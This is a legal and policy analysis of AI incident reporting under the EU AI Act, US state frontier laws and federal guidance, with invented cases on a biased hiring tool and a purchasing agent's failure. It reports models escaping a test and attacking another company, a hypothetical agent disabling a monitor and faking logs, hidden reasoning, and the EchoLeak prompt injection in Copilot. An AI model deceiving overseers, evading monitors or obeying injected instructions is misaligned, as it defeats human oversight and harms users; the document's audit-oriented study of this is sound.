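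The AI Office's powers over a provider that does not cooperate are less clear. Soares writes that the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), doubts that it can keep a model off the European market and considers fines its strongest enforcement tool.

### Models that escape a test before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A developer can therefore provoke failures in an unfinished model without having to report each one. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply.

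In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The wording of Article 2(8) does not clearly cover such a case, because OpenAI had not planned a real-world test but the attack had real-world effects. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

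The Commission has cautiously taken a similar view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. If internal use does count, a company could have to file reports on a model it never sold. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that models used only in-house may fall under the Act.

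The opposing case rests on the Act's origins in product law. "Placing on the market" means supplying something in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a research model in a laboratory has not obviously been supplied in this way. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exception for real-world testing may not help much either, because the Act describes a testing plan with objectives, a method and a set duration, which suggests that its drafters had deliberate trials in mind.

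The Commission's view is easiest to defend when a company later releases the model or already uses it in its ordinary work, and hardest to defend when the model exists only as an experiment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) similarly concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers a case-by-case approach too uncertain and wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation. He says the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad.

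This dispute matters for audits because a report on an escape during testing could reach the authorities before release, when a pre-deployment auditor could still act on it. Most incident reports, by contrast, concern a product that people already use. Until the Commission clarifies the exemption, a provider whose model has affected someone else's systems would be prudent to send at least an initial report.

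### A hiring system that rejects one ethnic group more often

Suppose a company launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028, after the rules for stand-alone systems have begun to apply. A retailer uses it on 2,400 applications. The tool passes 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants from the ethnic majority (60%) but only 144 of the 400 from one minority (36%). If it had passed both groups at the same 60% rate, another 96 minority applicants would have reached a recruiter.

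It is quite possible that nobody notices the bias. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the recruiters see only the CVs that the tool passed. The provider may have every score but no record of anyone's ethnicity. The retailer could compare outcomes across ethnic groups if it holds that information. The Omnibus has made this easier by adding Article 4a, which permits deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, but does not oblige them to look. The first sign could equally be a complaint from an applicant.

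Suppose the retailer does compare the groups and finds the gap on Monday 6 March 2028. Filtering job applications is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk. Causation is also fairly clear, because the European Commission's draft gives the example of a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates before the employer considers them.

The difficult question is whether the gap is a serious incident. One of the draft's examples of a reportable infringement is a system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, but this tool excludes nobody outright. A lawyer would have to judge whether the gap breaches EU equality law, which sometimes lets an employer justify a difference in outcomes, and whether harm to 96 people is "large scale". The provider need not resolve every doubt before filing, because an initial report may be incomplete.

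If the retailer concludes that the incident is serious, it must inform the provider immediately. Under the draft, this means within 24 hours, so by 7 March. The retailer must then inform any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the retailer takes on the provider's duties under the draft.

The provider has to report as soon as it thinks it reasonably likely that the tool caused the gap, and by 21 March at the latest. That date counts the 15 days from the retailer's discovery. The Act refers to the day on which the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so counting from the earlier date is safer. The deadline would be 8 March if the incident were a widespread infringement. It can count as one if the same unlawful practice by the same company harms people's collective interests in at least three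 member states at once. A provider with customers across Europe should therefore check those customers' results on the first day.

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system, for example by retraining the model, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as changes that can affect this evaluation. The retailer can stop using the tool in the meantime, which protects new applicants and leaves the evidence intact.

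The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law allows an authority to have a product withdrawn or recalled, or to prohibit its sale, if the product presents a serious risk. The authority must also inform the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

If the company had launched the same tool in January 2027 and never significantly changed its design, none of these duties would apply, even though the harm to the 96 applicants would be the same. Equality law would still protect them, but an auditor would find no report under the AI Act.

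In the 2028 case, a later assessor could ask for the following documents:

| Document | Who should have it | What an assessor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Provider | Whether the provider intended to compare results between groups |
| Monitoring data and analyses | Provider | When the gap first became visible |
| Retailer's notice | Retailer and provider | When the provider learned of the gap |
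| Initial and complete incident reports | Provider and authority | What the provider believed had happened, and how its account changed |
| Risk assessment and record of corrective action | Provider | Whether the correction dealt with the cause |
| Notice of planned changes to the system | Provider and authority | Which version failed and what the provider altered |
| Record of official measures | Authority | Whether the authority restricted the tool |

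Article 73 gives an independent auditor no right to see any of these. The authority can see the incident reports, but anyone else needs the provider's consent. The most important evidence may also be gone, because Article 4a bars the retailer from passing the applicants' ethnicity data to others and requires it to delete the data once the bias is corrected. An assessor who arrives a year later might see the pass rates of 60% and 36% but be unable to recalculate them, so the retailer should keep the method and the group totals.

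If the provider decides the gap was not a serious incident, it files no report. Article 73 does not require it to record that decision, so an assessor should ask for a list of events the provider considered but did not report, with the reasons for each.

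## Deciding whether an event must be reported in the United States and elsewhere

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents. Medical devices and vehicles have their own reporting rules, but for most other AI products, any duty to report comes from state law. Three states have passed reporting laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws are aimed at extreme events, so a developer could have serious product failures for a year without having to report any of them to a state.

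### What federal law already covers

Some general laws apply to AI incidents, depending on their consequences. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

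These laws do not apply when a company finds alarming behaviour in a test but no data has leaked and no investors or consumers have been harmed. Merken and Scarcella conclude that the company may then have no clear duty to disclose the finding publicly. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change this.

### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

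1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

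"Catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

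New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act had tied reports to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The three states define a reportable event in almost the same words, so a developer can decide once whether an event qualifies and then work out each state's deadline.

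| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers of any size, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Frontier developers of any size |
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
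| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
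| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| May an auditor see the reports? | No audit duty and no right of access | No audit duty and no right of access | Yearly audit from 2028, with access to "reasonably necessary" materials |

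The penalties in California's law apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that has trained a big enough model must still report, although CalMatters (2025) describes the law as targeting only companies above the revenue threshold. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that annual revenue for any company that can be fined, so the fine alone is a weak reason to file an embarrassing report.

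### Product failures the triggers leave out

The biased CV-screening tool in the European example might require a serious incident report in the EU. If a retailer in Chicago used the same tool in 2028, nobody would have to report the gap under the Illinois law. The law covers developers, so the retailer has no duty to report, and the company that built the tool has probably never trained a frontier model. If the tool runs on another company's frontier model, the law covers that company, but discrimination is not on the list of incidents. The law excludes a biased credit model for the same reasons. Discrimination law still applies in both cases, but an auditor could not expect to find a critical safety incident report. CalMatters reports that critics of SB 53 also object that it omits disinformation and systems that governments use to profile or score people.

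Chatbots are a harder case. Suppose a user dies after a chatbot encourages them to stop taking their medication. The death meets part of the third definition, but the definition also requires a "loss of control", which none of the three laws defines. A developer would probably argue that a model giving terrible advice through its normal product is still under control. The definition of catastrophic risk supports that argument. It refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests the drafters had an escaping model in mind. On this reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the flattering version of GPT-4o even if someone had died after following its advice.

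The thresholds also exclude some events that plainly concern frontier safety. A thief who copies a model's weights could strip out its safeguards, but under the first definition the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. By then, the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives its signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind. An autonomous cyberattack that causes $900 million of damage and no injuries would not meet the second definition, and a fall in the victim's share price would not count towards the damage total.

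There is a case for starting with a short list of extreme events, because California's reports go to an emergency office and SB 53 states that their purpose is to alert authorities to risks to public safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but it does not settle how severe an event must be before companies have to disclose it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and says California should make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The triggers look too narrow for that aim, because three of the four definitions require harm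 to have happened already.

### The clause on models that deceive their developers

The fourth definition is the exception. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this clause determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable at all. Each of its conditions excludes something:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques. Openly ignoring an instruction is not enough.
- It must have used them against its developer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, the tip could have misled the police, but that was not deception of Anthropic.
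- The aim must have been to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- The event must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A model that conceals its actions during a test of hacking skills might therefore still qualify, because the testers set out to provoke hacking and not deception.
- The manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. None of the laws explains how to measure this.

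The last condition leaves the developer the most discretion. For example, a coding agent used inside the company that built it might switch off a monitor to finish a dull task sooner, then write false log entries to hide this. The developer might call this corner-cutting with no link to mass casualties. A sceptical reviewer could answer that a model willing and able to fool its monitor has removed one of the main protections against a catastrophe. Both positions are defensible under the text. A developer that reports the event must give its reasons, but one that decides not to report files nothing, and the reporting provisions do not require it to record why.

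The state might still learn of such an event another way. Large frontier developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for handling these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.

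The deadlines differ most when the facts emerge gradually. Suppose an engineer at this company reads the false log entries at 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, and a review confirms on Wednesday 10 March that the event qualifies. If Friday's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief, the Illinois report is due at 4 p.m. on Monday 8 March, two days before the review ends. New York's deadline also runs from a reasonable belief, and although the law includes a formal determination as an alternative starting point, waiting for one would be risky. In California the company has until 20 March, or until 25 March if "discovering" the incident means confirming it. A company subject to all three laws should plan to meet the Monday deadline.

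### What the reports contain and who can read them

A critical safety incident report can be short. On the form that each state must provide, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The laws do not require the developer to identify the model version, attach logs or explain the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires regular updates. New York's state office may consider additional requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

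The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts them from the state's freedom of information law, even if the office passes a report to another government body. The California Legislature justified its own exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but less so once the developer has fixed it, and the exemption has no end date.

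State officials may share reports with other parts of government, but the provisions on sharing do not mention independent auditors. The exemptions govern what the state must release on request and do not stop a developer from showing an auditor its own copy. An auditor should therefore ask the developer for every report it has filed and, as in the EU, for a list of the events it decided not to report.

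The yearly summaries will probably be of limited help, because they contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents that the state has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. With so few frontier developers and such a high threshold, the number of incidents in a summary could easily be zero, even in a year with many lesser failures.

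### The audit in Illinois

All three states considered compulsory audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

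Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

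This auditor may not be able to read incident reports. The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which deals with the developer's published safety framework, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. A developer could therefore argue that the reports are outside the audit's scope.

The auditor has a good argument for seeing the incident reports. Section 10 requires the company's framework to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and requires the company to follow that framework. It is hard to check whether the company did so without seeing how it handled an incident. The auditor can demand all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, which should include the reports. Section 17 supports this reading. It lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state law, but only if that standard requires independent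 audits of risk assessments and of "critical safety incident reporting".

The developer may still set conditions on access to protect trade secrets or security, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking and copying. An auditor who expects to rely on incident records should settle these conditions before accepting the job, because a finding will be difficult to defend a year later without notes or copies to support it.

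### Federal steps in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the White House created a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on real websites, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

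The demand is much broader than any of the state laws because it has no threshold of harm. But its "must" is a political demand, because a task force cannot create a general legal duty or a fine by announcing one. The demand also does not define which events count or how many hours "immediately" allows. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the federal government still has reason to comply.

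The day after that meeting, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unlike the state laws, the practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

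The state and federal definitions can give very different answers for the same event:

| Event | Do the state laws require a report? | Is it a control incident under the federal practices? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects one ethnic group more often | No | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, it is a cybersecurity incident |
| An agent files visa applications on a live government site after the practice form fails to load | No | Probably |
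| An agent hides from its developer that it has switched off a monitor | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably |
| An outsider tricks an agent into breaking its limits | Only if one of the four definitions applies | No, because the outsider is the primary cause |

An auditor would learn most from the third and fourth events, because both reveal a weak control before anyone is hurt. Under current law, the fullest reports of such events will come from companies that report voluntarily.

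Federal guidance could still become enforceable through the states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Even a guidance document can qualify if the state designates it. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document and then fails to do so breaks state law. The October practices would probably need firm reporting deadlines before a state could treat them as equivalent. New York would also require a copy of each report sent to federal authorities.

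Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Of the three state frontier AI laws and the federal steps of autumn 2026, only SB 53 binds developers as of early December 2026.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

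South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose AI systems were trained with very large amounts of computing power must set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not set a deadline for reporting each incident.

China has no single reporting law for all AI incidents, but several rules cover some of them. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules do not clearly cover a faulty hiring decision that involves neither illegal content nor a security failure.

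The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no general duty to report AI incidents. Its data protection law requires an organisation to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This duty would cover a chatbot that leaks customers' records but not one that gives them dangerous advice. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to make a company report an incident.

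## Investigating an incident and writing a report an auditor can use

A company can meet California's reporting duty by giving the incident's date, the reason it is reportable and a short statement of what happened. An auditor can learn from such a report that a system failed, but not why it failed or whether an earlier test should have revealed the problem. Finding that out takes an investigation, and the evidence can disappear within weeks.

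In an invented case, a chain of dental clinics buys supplies through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser and a payment account. On Tuesday 9 March 2027, a manager asks it to reorder 300 boxes of gloves from the cheapest approved supplier. The agent pays €2,400 to a company the chain has never approved. The gloves arrive on Friday without the safety certificate the clinics need, and the seller refuses a refund. Purchasing is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so Article 73 does not require a report. But the agent's provider has many other customers, some of whom place far larger orders.

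### From the logs to a correction

The provider should preserve the evidence, reconstruct the sequence of events, separate causes from contributing conditions, decide on corrections and record what it still does not know, in that order.

The provider should preserve the records first, because companies delete them on a schedule. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. On a 30-day schedule, the logs of the glove order would be deleted on 8 April. The provider should stop the deletion, copy the logs and record the agent's exact build, the version of the underlying model, its settings and its standing instructions. It should also save the state of any outside tool the agent used, such as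 that morning's list of approved suppliers, since the clinics may edit the list the next day.

The investigators then put the records in chronological order. At 09:14:05 the agent requested the supplier list from an online service, which refused because it had received too many requests. The agent's scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, turned the refusal into an empty list. The agent wrote in its reasoning that no restrictions applied. It searched the web and placed the order at 09:14:31. The payment tool accepted the order because only purchases above €5,000 need a manager's approval.

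Several things went wrong here, and investigators cannot tell from the logs alone which of them mattered. They can use the causation test in the European Commission's draft guidance here too, which counts something as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. A contributing condition made the harm more likely or worse, but the harm could easily have happened anyway. The investigators apply the test by replaying the task in a copy of the system with payments disabled, changing one thing at a time. They repeat each replay because an agent may act differently on every run.

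| Build | Supplier-list service | Orders to an unapproved supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.5, in use on 9 March | Refuses the request | 14 of 20 |
| 4.2.5 | Works | 0 of 20 |
| 4.2.3, an older build that passes on an error message instead of an empty list | Refuses the request | 3 of 20 |

The refused request and the empty list both count as causes, because if either had been absent, the order would probably have gone to an approved supplier. The €5,000 limit is a contributing condition, because a manager might have caught the mistake or might have approved an unfamiliar name without checking. Twenty runs are few, since even a system that fails in 14% of runs would get through all 20 without a failure about 5% of the time.

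The replays also help the provider choose a correction. If the provider only asks the list service to accept more requests, the next outage will produce the same mistake. If it restores the error message, the agent may still guess in roughly three outages out of 20. A stronger correction is for the payment tool to reject any supplier that is not on the list, and to reject every order when it cannot read the list. This correction does not depend on the agent's judgement, but it prevents the clinics from ordering through the agent during an outage.

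Finally, the provider records what it does not know, such as whether other customers' agents made the same mistake. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark details as known, estimated or unknown. An auditor can then distinguish measurements from guesses, and tell whether a detail is missing because nobody investigated it or because nobody could establish it.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

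An investigator without a framework tends to find the kind of cause they already know how to fix. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident from a person's error back to the decisions and conditions behind it. Their framework sorts the causes of AI agents' failures into three groups.

System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and they stay the same wherever people use it. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular situation, such as a vague request or a web page that contains hidden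 instructions for the agent.

Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice wrongly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

| Group | In the glove order | Evidence an investigator needs |
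|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding turned a refusal into an empty list | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation and code, record of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The list service refused the request, and the agent could spend up to €5,000 without approval | The user's request, the material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, errors and state |
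| Cognitive errors | Understanding: the agent took an empty list to mean that any supplier was allowed | The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions |

The written reasoning, the actions and their timestamps can help with all three groups. To replay the event, investigators also need the exact settings and access to the same model version. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or an agent does riskier work, such as spending money. Reports could contain redacted extracts, with the complete logs available to investigators on request.

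Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups, so "the agent misunderstood the list" describes the failure but only begins to explain it. An agent's written reasoning can also be unreliable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not always match what produced their answers, and in which training that penalised models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning. In the glove case, the replays are therefore better evidence than the agent's own account.

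EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can establish without internal records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could infer that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter out the malicious text. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors might need different remedies, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. The example does not show whether investigators with full records would agree on the causes.

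Pittaras and McGregor (2022) faced the same limit in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, where they used experts to infer technical causes for entries in the AI Incident Database. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minority groups, a failure this method attributed to "distributional bias". An investigator with internal records might have found out whether the cause was faulty instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers, which a developer could correct.

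### What the reporting forms ask for

Three published forms show what a reporter would have to record. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft for providers with a legal duty to report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which is for anyone, including members of the public. It has 29 criteria, selected from 88 in four existing schemes, and only seven are mandatory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists information to report under future mandatory schemes.

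| | Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Software and firmware versions, model, serial and batch numbers, EU database number | One optional text field for name and version | No version field, but asks for the documents in which developers describe a system, its model and its training data |
| Deployment context | Intended purpose, and whether the operator was a professional user | Optional: industry, business function, breadth of deployment, task, level of autonomy | Purpose, sector, location, safeguards already in place |
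| Cause | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Mandatory: the system's link to the incident, such as direct cause or contributing factor. Optional: role of the training data, the model or other AI systems | Technical factors, kept apart from others such as misuse and weak governance |
| Severity | Type of harm and estimated number of users affected | Mandatory: a scale from hazard to disaster | Seven factors, including duration, frequency and whether the harm can be remedied |

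The Commission's form is the best of the three at identifying a product, although serial and batch numbers suit a machine better than an online service. It has no question about how much freedom the system had to act, which matters a great deal when an agent can spend money. The OECD's form covers autonomy and has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. Its version field is also optional, understandably, because a member of the public may not know which version they used. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want further details from people with privileged access.

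The OECD's list of causes is flawed because it makes "overreliance and intentional misuse" a single option, which would put a manager who trusted the agent too much in the same category as a fraudster. Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from others partly to distinguish intentional harm from accidents. Their seven severity factors are the most informative of the three approaches but also the hardest to fill in early, since nobody would know on the day the gloves arrived whether the clinics could recover the money.

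Unlike the Commission's form, the CSET and OECD forms also have a place to report near misses, such as an order that the manager spots and cancels in time.

### Quick reports and complete ones

A quick report lets an authority warn others and gives the provider a reason to save its logs before they expire, but it contains little about causes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. But a form that requires a full causal analysis at the start either delays the report or leads the provider to guess. The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, for instance, was not obvious at first even to OpenAI.

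The glove case has the same problem on a small scale. On Friday 12 March the provider knows what the agent bought and which build it was running. If the provider had to enter a cause on a form that day, it might well choose "human error", since the manager had not named a supplier. The replays would later show that this was wrong, but the first answer could already be in a database.

Reporting in stages avoids this if somebody insists on the final report. The European Commission published a separate form for the most capable general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the EU's Code of Practice, according to act legal, the first report covers seven of nine items, including the chain of events and the model involved. The root cause can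 follow, along with any near misses or other patterns from monitoring that seem connected. Act legal also notes that the form lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a reader could mistake an early guess for a conclusion.

The Commission's form for high-risk systems does have such a field. It also lets a provider close a case by explaining why the incident turned out not to be reportable. An auditor should read these explanations because they show how the provider decides which incidents to report.

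### The fields that link a report to an audit

An auditor reading an incident report wants to know whether the failure undermines an earlier audit. None of the three forms has a direct question about which earlier test covered the behaviour, what that test found or whether the system has changed since. CSET's list comes closest, because it includes existing safeguards and model documentation that describes the data used in evaluations, but the reporter does not have to connect any of this to the failure. The only related question on the Commission's high-risk form is whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate.

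The missing fields would let an auditor distinguish between very different situations. If no test covered the behaviour, the audit had a gap. If a test covered it and the system passed, either the test was unrealistic or the system changed afterwards. The safeguard matters because an audit may have relied on it for other conclusions, which its failure would also weaken. A completed report on the glove order could look like this:

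| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Final, 26 March 2027; initial report filed 12 March | Known |
| System | Purchasing agent, build 4.2.5; underlying model dated 11 January 2027 | Known |
| Use | Dental clinics; no approval needed for orders up to €5,000 | Known |
| Event and harm | On 9 March the agent bought gloves from an unapproved supplier; €2,400 lost, nobody injured | Known |
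| Causes | Supplier-list service refused a request; scaffolding turned the refusal into an empty list; agent treated this as permission | First two known, third estimated |
| Contributing condition | No manager reviewed the order | Estimated |
| Earlier test | Supplier-selection test in the February 2027 audit, on build 4.2.3 with the same model | Known |
| What it found | None of 200 orders went to an unapproved supplier; the list was available every time | Known |
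| Safeguard relied on | Agent checks the approved list before buying; failed when the list was unavailable | Known |
| Changes since the test | Build 4.2.5 (22 February) replaced an error message with an empty list | Known |
| Replays with the service refusing requests | Wrong supplier in 14 of 20 runs on build 4.2.5 and 3 of 20 on build 4.2.3 | Known |
| Correction | Build 4.2.6 (24 March) blocks payment to suppliers not on the list, and all orders if the list is unavailable | Known |
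| Still open | Whether other customers were affected; log search due 2 April | Unknown |

With this report, the auditor can see that February's result was accurate for the conditions tested but did not cover outages. The update made the failure much more likely, but the audited build already had the weakness, so the audit had not merely gone out of date. The next audit should test orders placed while the list service is down, slow or returning only part of the list. The auditor should also check whether any other safeguard depends on that service.

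### Signs of a poor investigation

Providers may be tempted to blame the user, particularly in the EU, where the European Commission's draft guidance excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. The usual sign is a report that gives "user error" as the cause without explaining why an ordinary mistake could do so much damage. In the glove case, such a report would give the cause as "the manager failed to specify a supplier". A reviewer should ask how many other users give similar instructions. If many do, the error was foreseeable and the provider should have designed the product to allow for it. A provider investigating its own product has an interest in the answer, which is one argument for the independent investigation agency that Dixon and Frase propose.

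Some investigators stop at the first cause they find. Their report lists only that cause, and the correction removes only the event that set off the failure, such as the limit on requests to the supplier list. It helps to ask what would happen if that event occurred again. Broad labels can hide this mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Investigators using a scheme that records too little context might file both under the same type of harm and technical cause, although the two would need different tests.

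Lost logs show up as gaps in the timeline, approximate times instead of exact ones, or a summary in place of the original records. Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, according to act legal, but this does little to help if the logs expired before anyone discovered the incident. The report should state what is missing, when it was deleted and whether the provider knew of the failure at the time. If the provider did know, it needs to explain the deletion. Routine deletion before the provider knew is a weakness in its monitoring.

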